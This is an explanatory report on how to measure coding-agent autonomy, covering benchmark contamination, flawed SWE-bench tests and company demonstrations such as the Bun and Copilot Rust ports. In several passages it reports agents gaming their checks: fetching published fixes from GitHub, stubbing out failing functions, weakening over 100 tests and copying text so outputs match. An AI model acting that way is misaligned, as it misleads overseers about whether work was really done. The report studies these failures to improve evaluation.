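# How to tell whether coding agents are becoming more autonomous: independent measurement and company claims

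## What a claim of autonomy says, and what else could explain a better score

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, write code, run commands and continue over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Older programming assistants completed a line of code or suggested a function while a person typed. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and works across a whole software project until it has a result to return. Coding agents are already widely used. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five leading agents submitted within six months.

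Companies that sell coding agents often present a new model as more autonomous than the one before. Autonomy here means how much of a task an agent completes correctly without human help. It is hard to measure because companies and researchers use the word for several different quantities, and the scores they offer as evidence can rise for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

### How a coding agent works

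The language model at the centre of a coding agent takes in text and returns text, and it "never acts on its own", as Gui writes in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). The scaffold, also called a harness, carries out the actions. It is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools and manages its working loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs a command. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back. The loop ends when a reply contains no such request, and the user receives that reply as the final answer.

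Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace one run of Qwen Code, an agent for the Qwen family of models. The task was to fix a program that failed an automatic test. The agent ran the test to confirm the failure, read the relevant files, worked out what to change, edited the code and ran the test again, repeating this until everything passed. The agent sends the full history back to the model at each step, and vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so long runs become expensive. Whoever runs an agent can set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during a task.

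People can enter this loop at several points. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that some scaffolds ask the user to confirm an edit or a command before it takes effect. The agent may also stop to ask a question, or the user may interrupt because the agent has gone wrong. Correcting the agent, answering its question or redirecting it during a task is an intervention, but clicking "approve" is not, even though the user has to be present to do it.

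### Four quantities that share one name

Suppose a firm tries two agents. Agent A takes ten hours to finish a task that a skilled programmer could do in one. Agent B takes one hour to finish a task that would take the programmer ten. Nobody intervenes while agent A works, but agent B's user has to correct it twice. The firm trusts agent A with most of its small repairs and agent B with the occasional large job.

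| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task completed (time a person needs) | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Unattended running time | 10 hours | 1 hour, in three stretches |
| Interventions | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the firm's programming work delegated | 60% | 5% |

A salesperson for agent A could truthfully advertise ten hours of autonomous work, even though agent B did a job that was ten times as hard.

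The best-known independent measurement tracks task difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the task length at which it predicts that an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here is the time a skilled person takes. Despite the name, the figure is not how long an agent can act autonomously, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) also ties autonomy to how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without help, but argues against measuring complexity by human time, because that mixes the demands of the task with differences in ability among the people who were timed.

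Running time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. We would expect a jump at each launch if better models were the only cause, so growing trust among users, more ambitious requests and changes to the product probably contributed. Anthropic calls the measure "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", partly because a better model may do the same work faster.

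A long run can also be a bad sign. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three models on 642 programming tasks, the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), Arjmandi stopped 81 runs at a 20-minute limit and found that 22 of them already contained a correct solution, so those agents had kept running after solving the task. Total hours can also mislead. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest users inside the company generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only because many agents run at the same time.

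How often people intervene is closer to what most people mean by autonomy, but it depends on the person as much as on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as judged by the company's own model, Claude. A real improvement in the agent would produce these results, but so would staff learning to write clearer requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning. Yet the ratings for each activity ranged from close supervision to independent work, and developers differed from one another much more than activities did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can build a closely or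 loosely supervised product around the same model.

The share of work delegated also depends on adoption. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's employees got from Codex and ChatGPT together, compared with 63% at other organizations and 16.5% among individuals. OpenAI presents its own staff as an example of how people use these tools once cost, access and training are mostly no longer obstacles. The share delegated can therefore rise as those obstacles shrink, without any change in what an agent can do.

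OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports all four quantities and shows how far they can diverge. Agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, and researchers handed over a widening range of work at rising success rates. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Judging whether agents complete work correctly without help requires considering difficulty and interventions together, while running time and delegation provide only indirect evidence.

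### Seven rival explanations for a rising score

Most published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For coding agents, the tasks often come from the history of real software projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the problem was fixed. The evaluator then runs hidden tests, which are automatic checks the agent has not seen, to decide whether the agent's code counts as correct.

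Every benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the best model scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the remaining differences may be due to chance.

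Saturation conceals progress. The opposite danger is a score that rises without any gain in autonomy. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* records. Greater autonomy could explain such a rise. So could any of these:

1. Contamination: the model's training data contained the benchmark's problems or solutions.
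2. Faulty grading or reward hacking: the tests accept wrong work, or the agent earns a passing score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task.
3. A better scaffold or more spending: the software around the model improved, or the agent had a larger token budget, more time or more attempts.
4. Easier or different tasks: the newer score comes from another version or another part of the benchmark.
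5. More human help: people prepared, steered or repaired more of the work.
6. Selective reporting: the company published its favourable results and left out the rest.
7. Noise: the same setup scores differently each time it runs.

Each of these has happened, or plausibly could happen, in ordinary use. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had introduced. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". A model trained on a repair may reproduce it from memory, which doesn't help a user with a new bug.

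OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew that advice too, after auditing the benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Agents can also search for the answer. Gui found that nearly every model in a recent test tried to do this on hard problems. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, and the models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

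Small differences in the task set can matter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model would have failed all 23 missing problems, a score of 70% on the shorter set would be 67% on the full one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation between success and failure, the choice among three models for 2.7% and the choice of scaffold for 0.3%. The choice of model would presumably account for more in a comparison of old models with new ones, but a change of tasks could easily have a much larger effect.

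Benchmarks rule out human help better than they rule out other explanations for a better score, because nobody assists the agent during a run. Company demonstrations and records of daily use can rule it out only if they include a count of human interventions. People also help before the agent starts when they turn a vague request into a precise one, which is part of the job. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

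It is unclear how common selective reporting is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared how capable models look on benchmarks that leading developers report publicly with how capable they look on benchmarks that those developers don't report, and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting or of tuning to the test. The comparison used only nine benchmarks of one kind and ten of the other, so it could have missed a modest bias.

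Benchmark scores vary by chance more than many announcements allow for. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. A gain of two or three points from one run of each model may therefore be due to chance. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's engineers ran the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, and they point out that a momentary rise in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

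### Why a better scaffold is a special case

Contamination raises a score without helping the user, but a better scaffold can make the product more autonomous. People who buy a coding agent usually get the model and the scaffold together, so they benefit if the new scaffold recovers from errors that used to need a person. The model itself has not improved, which matters to anyone who wants to forecast what models will do next or use the model with other software. More spending can also give the user a better result without a better model, but the user could perhaps have had the same result by paying more to run the old one.

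Studies disagree about how much the scaffold affects results. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one model fixed through 35 releases of Qwen Code and found no significant gain in tasks solved, though later releases used nearly twice the tokens. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most earlier work, also repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating the run did, though for some models it changed more and for others fewer. These results suggest that some of the large gaps in single-run comparisons were noise. But they mostly concern short repairs, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) still lists how to divide credit between model and scaffold on long tasks as an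 open measurement problem.

### What a sound comparison over time holds fixed

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". To credit a higher score to the model, an evaluator has to change only the model and keep the tasks, grading, scaffold, token budget, time limit and rules on internet access and human help the same. The evaluator also has to repeat the runs, publish all the results and use enough tasks. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points four times in five.

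The scaffold is the hardest of these to settle. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what is possible at the frontier. A standard scaffold may suit one model badly and understate its ability, so evaluators do some elicitation, which means adjusting the scaffold, prompts and budget to bring out a model's best performance. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on every task in a separate test set and checks the runs for reward hacking. Every model goes through the same procedure, but the scaffold can differ. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) instead recommends that leaderboards rank pairs of model and scaffold and show the cost of each. In its experiment, the same model passed about the same number of tasks in different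 scaffolds, but used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one as in another.

A flawed test gives wrong results even if it is run under the same conditions every year. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates the question of whether a task requires the ability being measured from the question of whether a pass means that the agent did the task. A fixed set of public tasks also becomes less useful over time, because its solutions get into training data and models eventually score near the maximum. Results on a new set can't be compared with earlier ones unless the evaluator runs the old models on it too. Arjmandi dealt with contamination by taking tasks from four private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' stated training cut-offs. However, the tasks have to stay private, so outsiders cannot inspect them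 for the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

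## Company demonstrations and long unattended runs

A company that launches a coding agent often shows it doing one impressive job. If outsiders can verify the demonstration, it proves that the agent can do that job under the conditions the company chose. But it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed at similar jobs, because the company picked the job and decided whether to publish the result. The best-documented cases of 2026 support much stronger conclusions than the demonstrations of 2024, mainly because they were published in more detail.

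### Devin and its first customers

Cognition, an American startup, announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with its own command line, code editor and browser that could carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". The company also said that Devin had completed real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, Outlook Business reported. Few people could check these claims because, as The Decoder noted, Cognition gave access only to selected developers from a waiting list and disclosed little about the models or software Devin used.

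The most concrete evidence was Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) stated that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted. The best earlier results were 1.96% for a model working unassisted and 4.80% for one that was told which files to edit. Cognition ran only 570 of the 2,294 tasks, but it chose them at random, and a sample of that size should be accurate to within about three percentage points. The comparison with earlier models was weaker evidence because they had answered without tools, while Devin could run code and try again, so some of the gain came from the scaffold.

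The evidence for the freelance claim was weaker. In April 2024 the programmer Carl Brown reviewed Cognition's video of an Upwork job and pointed out that the customer had asked for instructions to run an existing program on a cloud server. Devin wrote new code instead, and some of the errors it repaired on screen were in files it had created.

Customers could run their own trials once Devin went on general sale in December 2024. In *Testing Devin* (2024), tuliren, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, described giving it ten tasks on a chat application and spending $212. Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. The research lab Answer.AI then tested it on 20 tasks over a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results, and says the lab could not predict which tasks would succeed. Two of the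 three successes came at the start, so a review written after a few days would have been far more favourable.

With only 20 tasks, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, these customers counted their failures, which Cognition did not do in its video. Devin could also be useful despite a low success rate. Four months after the first trial, tuliren (2025) compared it to having three to five interns per engineer and considered it a good investment at $500 a month, although a person still had to finish its work.

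### Thirty hours, a browser and a compiler

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The best-known example was a chat application similar to Slack, which the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rodriguez said the model built "with no human stepping in". The announcement gave a running time but no code, log of the run or count of failed attempts, so outsiders could not judge how well the application worked or how long a programmer would have needed to write it.

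Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, said in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked in parallel for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code for a new web browser. Cursor posted the code, but developers who downloaded it found that it did not compile, so they could not run it. Automated checks on many recent changes had also failed. After Cursor repaired the build, outsiders got the browser to display real pages, with visible errors. The agents had also used existing open-source components for jobs such as reading the code of web pages, although Cursor's chief executive had described the rendering engine as built from scratch. A partly working browser is still a substantial result, but the line count and the length of the run, which made the headlines, do not measure whether the software works.

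The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a fuller account of a similar experiment in February 2026. Sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and passed about 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

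Carlini published the code and described its faults. The compiler relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its programs ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Users soon reported that on some machines the new compiler failed on a program that only prints "hello world", because it could not find the standard files such a program needs. The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put a lot of work into the tests and the environment around them. At one point all the agents got stuck on the same fault in the kernel, so Carlini had them compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. Each agent could then look for a different fault.

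### Two rewrites that went into use

The strongest cases so far are two translations of large programs into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port of Bun from Zig in May 2026 by its creator, Sumner. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move from TypeScript of GitHub's Copilot agent runtime, the scaffold behind the company's coding agents. Sumner and Toub both have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Some of the GitHub details in the table come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026).

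| | Bun | Copilot agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code | About 1 million lines added | More than 800,000 lines |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer monitored the agents on most days; no total hours given | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' work |
| Main check | Bun's existing test suite | Existing end-to-end tests |
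| Author's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one or two years |

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once in a repeating loop. One copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning.

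The loop went wrong several times. Within minutes the agents were disrupting one another's work with commands that shelved or discarded changes, so Sumner had those commands banned. Later, instead of fixing functions that would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins until Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule. The run was therefore not unattended for the full 11 days. Sumner does not report how many times he intervened, and a count would be hard to interpret because most of the corrections changed the instructions for the whole process, so a single one could affect thousands of files.

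Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the full test suite passed on every platform and that the tests were actually running. On one version of Linux, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks. It still missed 19 known faults, all of which the team has now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line that updated a list ran in test versions of the program but was left out of the released version.

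Outsiders could examine much of this. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, by kiriz, reconstructs the project from 6,755 public commits (saved changes to the code). Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun. The copy also contained the names of 563 Rust files, from which Willison concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Prisma, a database company, tested the port for memory leaks and connection failures it had encountered with the old version, then launched a public beta on it.

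Critics also found a weakness in the port. A main reason for moving to Rust was that its compiler rejects many memory errors, but it relaxes some of those protections in blocks that programmers mark "unsafe". Vaughan (2026) reports that outsiders counted 13,365 such blocks. Sumner gives a similar figure and adds that they hold about 4% of the code and that most are one line long. The port works, but its developers still have some work to do to make it safer.

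GitHub worked more gradually. Its engineers replaced one component at a time through 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and kept releasing the product throughout. For one component, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions on separate copies of the code. GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense, because teammates connected the new runtime to other software and reviewed the work. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Confidence in the code therefore depends heavily on the tests and on how the product behaves in use. Outside commentary on the GitHub project relies mostly on Toub's account, so it is a less independent check than the inspections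 of Bun.

Both cases rule out some rival explanations for a good result. Neither program had a Rust version that the model could have memorised, and people use both products every day. But we cannot tell from them how much the model contributed and how much came from the scaffold, the budget and the engineer in charge. Sumner, for example, created Bun and knew it thoroughly. Someone new to the code might not have noticed the same problems or known how to fix them.

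### Why ports and compilers suit agents

An agent can work for a long time without help if it can keep checking whether its work is correct. Compilers have strict rules for valid input and large collections of test programs, and Carlini could also compare results with GCC's. A port can be checked against the old program. Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes a port as a translation that keeps the behaviour, the special cases and the tests. In a port, people have already made the difficult decisions about what the program should do.

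According to Anthropic's guide to such projects, which @IT's *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話* (2026) summarises, the old code serves as a detailed specification. The work splits into thousands of files that agents can translate in parallel, and every compiler error or failed test becomes the next task. After Sumner's agents had translated all of Bun, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents worked through them without a person having to decide what to do next.

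The check can be a benchmark score or a performance measurement instead of a conventional test suite. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate OpenAI's Codex agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmark scores to guide repeated improvements. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's engineers set out to speed up its Claude app, the model worked best with a number to beat, such as a count of processor instructions.

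New products rarely come with such a check. Engineer's Codex points out that no test can show whether a feature should exist or whether a screen is pleasant to use. Agents still help with that kind of work, but people seem to do more of the deciding, so an agent's success in porting a million-line program doesn't imply that it could design one. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* describes how seven Anthropic engineers built a new system for storing the company's code, along with related tools, and moved the company onto it in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although it faced greater difficulties. The Anthropic project is impressive evidence of speed, but weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because seven engineers were working on it.

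### What to ask about a demonstration

**How many attempts failed?** If an agent succeeds at one large job in ten, a company that tries 20 such jobs has an 88% chance of at least one success to show. Anyone who sees only that success cannot tell this agent from one that succeeds nine times in ten. Anthropic's guide draws on ten packages of code that its developers moved in June 2026, but readers can't work out a failure rate from successes alone. The guide also says that in the worst case a team can delete its work and start again, so failure does little harm and is probably easy to leave out of a public account.

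A single success is still informative when the job is hard enough. An agent doesn't produce a working version of Bun by luck, and one verified port is enough to refute the claim that agents can't contribute to projects of that size. But a firm planning its own port also needs to know the success rate, the cost of failed attempts and how much expert attention the work will take.

**Who wrote the tests, and could the agents change them?** Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and new programs, so the same tests could be run on both. When Anthropic moved its main API, the service other software uses to reach its models, from Python to Rust, the agents had to translate the tests too, and they weakened more than 100 checks in the process. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in a week. By April 2026 the code passed about 98% of the tests but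 matched the old system on only about a quarter of real requests, according to *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026).

Engineers then compared the two systems on real traffic. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, they ran it once and fed its output through both systems, as menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* explains. Agents repaired the differences, and engineers reviewed each repair. They rejected one in which an agent had made the results match by copying a missing piece of text into the files. The new system took over public traffic in September, months after the agents had written most of the code. Anthropic's guide also recommends checking that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy.

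A useful account says how often people stepped in, how many hours they spent on preparation, supervision and review, and whether they corrected individual mistakes or changed the whole process. The work on the Claude app produced more than 3,000 changes in two weeks, with over 150 conversations running at once at its peak, but people set the goals and approved every change.

**Is the result in use?** Over months of use, real users try combinations that no test covers. Cursor's browser could attract attention before anyone outside the company had managed to run it. A fault in Bun can stop Claude Code from working for paying customers, so Anthropic had a strong reason to check that the port was sound before shipping it.

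## Benchmarks built from real code repositories

Unlike most company demonstrations, a benchmark counts failures as well as successes. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents take their tasks from repositories, where software projects keep their code and the history of its changes. SWE-bench, published in 2023, is the model for several others. It was a well-designed public test, but it lost much of its value within three years.

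### How SWE-bench turns a repair into a task

People who use open-source software report faults and request features in public posts called issues. A developer who writes a fix submits it as a pull request, often with new automatic tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then processed each candidate by program:

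1. Restore the code as it stood before the fix.
2. Add the new tests and run them. At least one has to fail, because the fault is still there.
3. Add the developer's fix and run the tests again. At least one test that failed before has to pass now.
4. Record the tests that passed both before and after the fix. These are regression tests, which reveal whether a change has broken something that used to work.

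This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue. It gets credit only if its code passes all the hidden tests, both those the old code fails and the regression tests.

On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's fix changes 33 lines. The agent therefore has to find a small fault in a large program, which is a realistic task. The benchmark's weakness is its tests, which developers wrote to check one particular fix but Jimenez and colleagues used to judge any fix an agent proposes.

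### SWE-bench Verified

One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the function to warn users that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. An agent cannot see that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, as described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three people checked each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to reject it. They judged 38.3% of the descriptions too vague and found that the tests in 61.1% of tasks might fail valid solutions. They rejected 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of new model announcements.

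GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference that came from the tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

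The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 tasks because they required one way of writing the solution and failed others that worked. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, calls for diagrams that show the types of data a program uses. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a solution that draws the diagrams correctly but names its function differently fails before any test runs.

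In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad, checking for things the description did not mention. For example, one original pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair correctly and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

Because the engineers looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail, they were likely to find tests that reject good work but miss tests that accept bad work. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than acceptance by a project's maintainers, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found.

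### What the models remembered

All the fixes in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train models on public code, so a model may have already seen the answers. OpenAI first noticed this contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

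OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task description, the developer's fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns per task, adjusting its prompts based on the replies. Another model judged how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself.

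All three models remembered some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's identification number and part of a sentence about a missing username. It wrote out the code of the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
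- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identification number. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. We don't know how many, because OpenAI published selected cases and no rate for the full 500. A model that recalls a task under persistent questioning also may not have relied on memory when it solved that task normally. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence that a model did rely on memory, because it mentioned the missing detail while working.

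Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, the task rewards memory over skill, because an agent that remembers the developer's fix will pass and one working only from the description will usually fail.

### How can a model score 96%?

If 59.4% of the 138 tasks are flawed, that makes 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score in February 2026 was just below that, but Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0%, averaged over five trials.

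A model that scores 96% fails 20 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model would still have passed the other 62.

The model may not have remembered all 62 answers. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some were presumably solvable, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. A capable model might guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions. It might also notice and fix the two unmentioned faults in the SymPy function.

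The auditors may also have been too strict. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, reasoning that maintainers had merged every fix and three reviewers had approved every task. If no model could pass a flawed task, that estimate would put the highest possible score between 90% and 95%, still slightly below 96%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Some agents have also found the developer's fix in the project's later history, which Epoch AI deletes before its own runs.

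Anthropic has published evidence against memorisation as the main cause of its models' SWE-bench results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a screen for memorised solutions, described in the *SWE-bench* and *Section 6* pages of an online summary. A Claude-based auditor scored solutions from 0 to 1 for signs of memorisation, and Anthropic recalculated the results with different cut-offs for excluding suspicious cases. Pass rates stayed about the same, and Mythos Preview led the earlier models at every cut-off.

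This is good evidence that copying did not produce the gain from one model to the next. But many of the flawed tasks require only a single remembered name, which an auditor would find much harder to recognise than a copied fix. Outsiders also have little to check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said the model still led its predecessor after excluding suspicious problems, but *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* points out that the company neither named those problems nor gave the score without them.

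A more direct check would be to alter the tasks, for example by changing the names that the hidden tests require and stating the new names in the description. Anthropic did something similar with CharXiv, a test of reading charts, and found that every model scored slightly higher on the altered questions. Without such a check for Verified, memory, good guesses and an overly strict audit probably each explain some of the 62 passes. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered three other versions of SWE-bench but not Verified.

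### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Verified uses only Python, while Pro's public tasks also cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Companies usually quote scores on the 731 public tasks. Another 276 come from private code and have a separate leaderboard. Scale AI holds back the other 858 and publishes no results for them.

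SWE-bench Pro reduced contamination. When OpenAI put the same kind of questions to models about Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post from the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes a check of 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the feature. Another task's tests date from when the project's own code was wrong. They require "is not one of" to mean the same as "is one of", so a correct solution fails.

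OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents examined the tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken. In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken lies between the two results. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space while the hidden test expects two.

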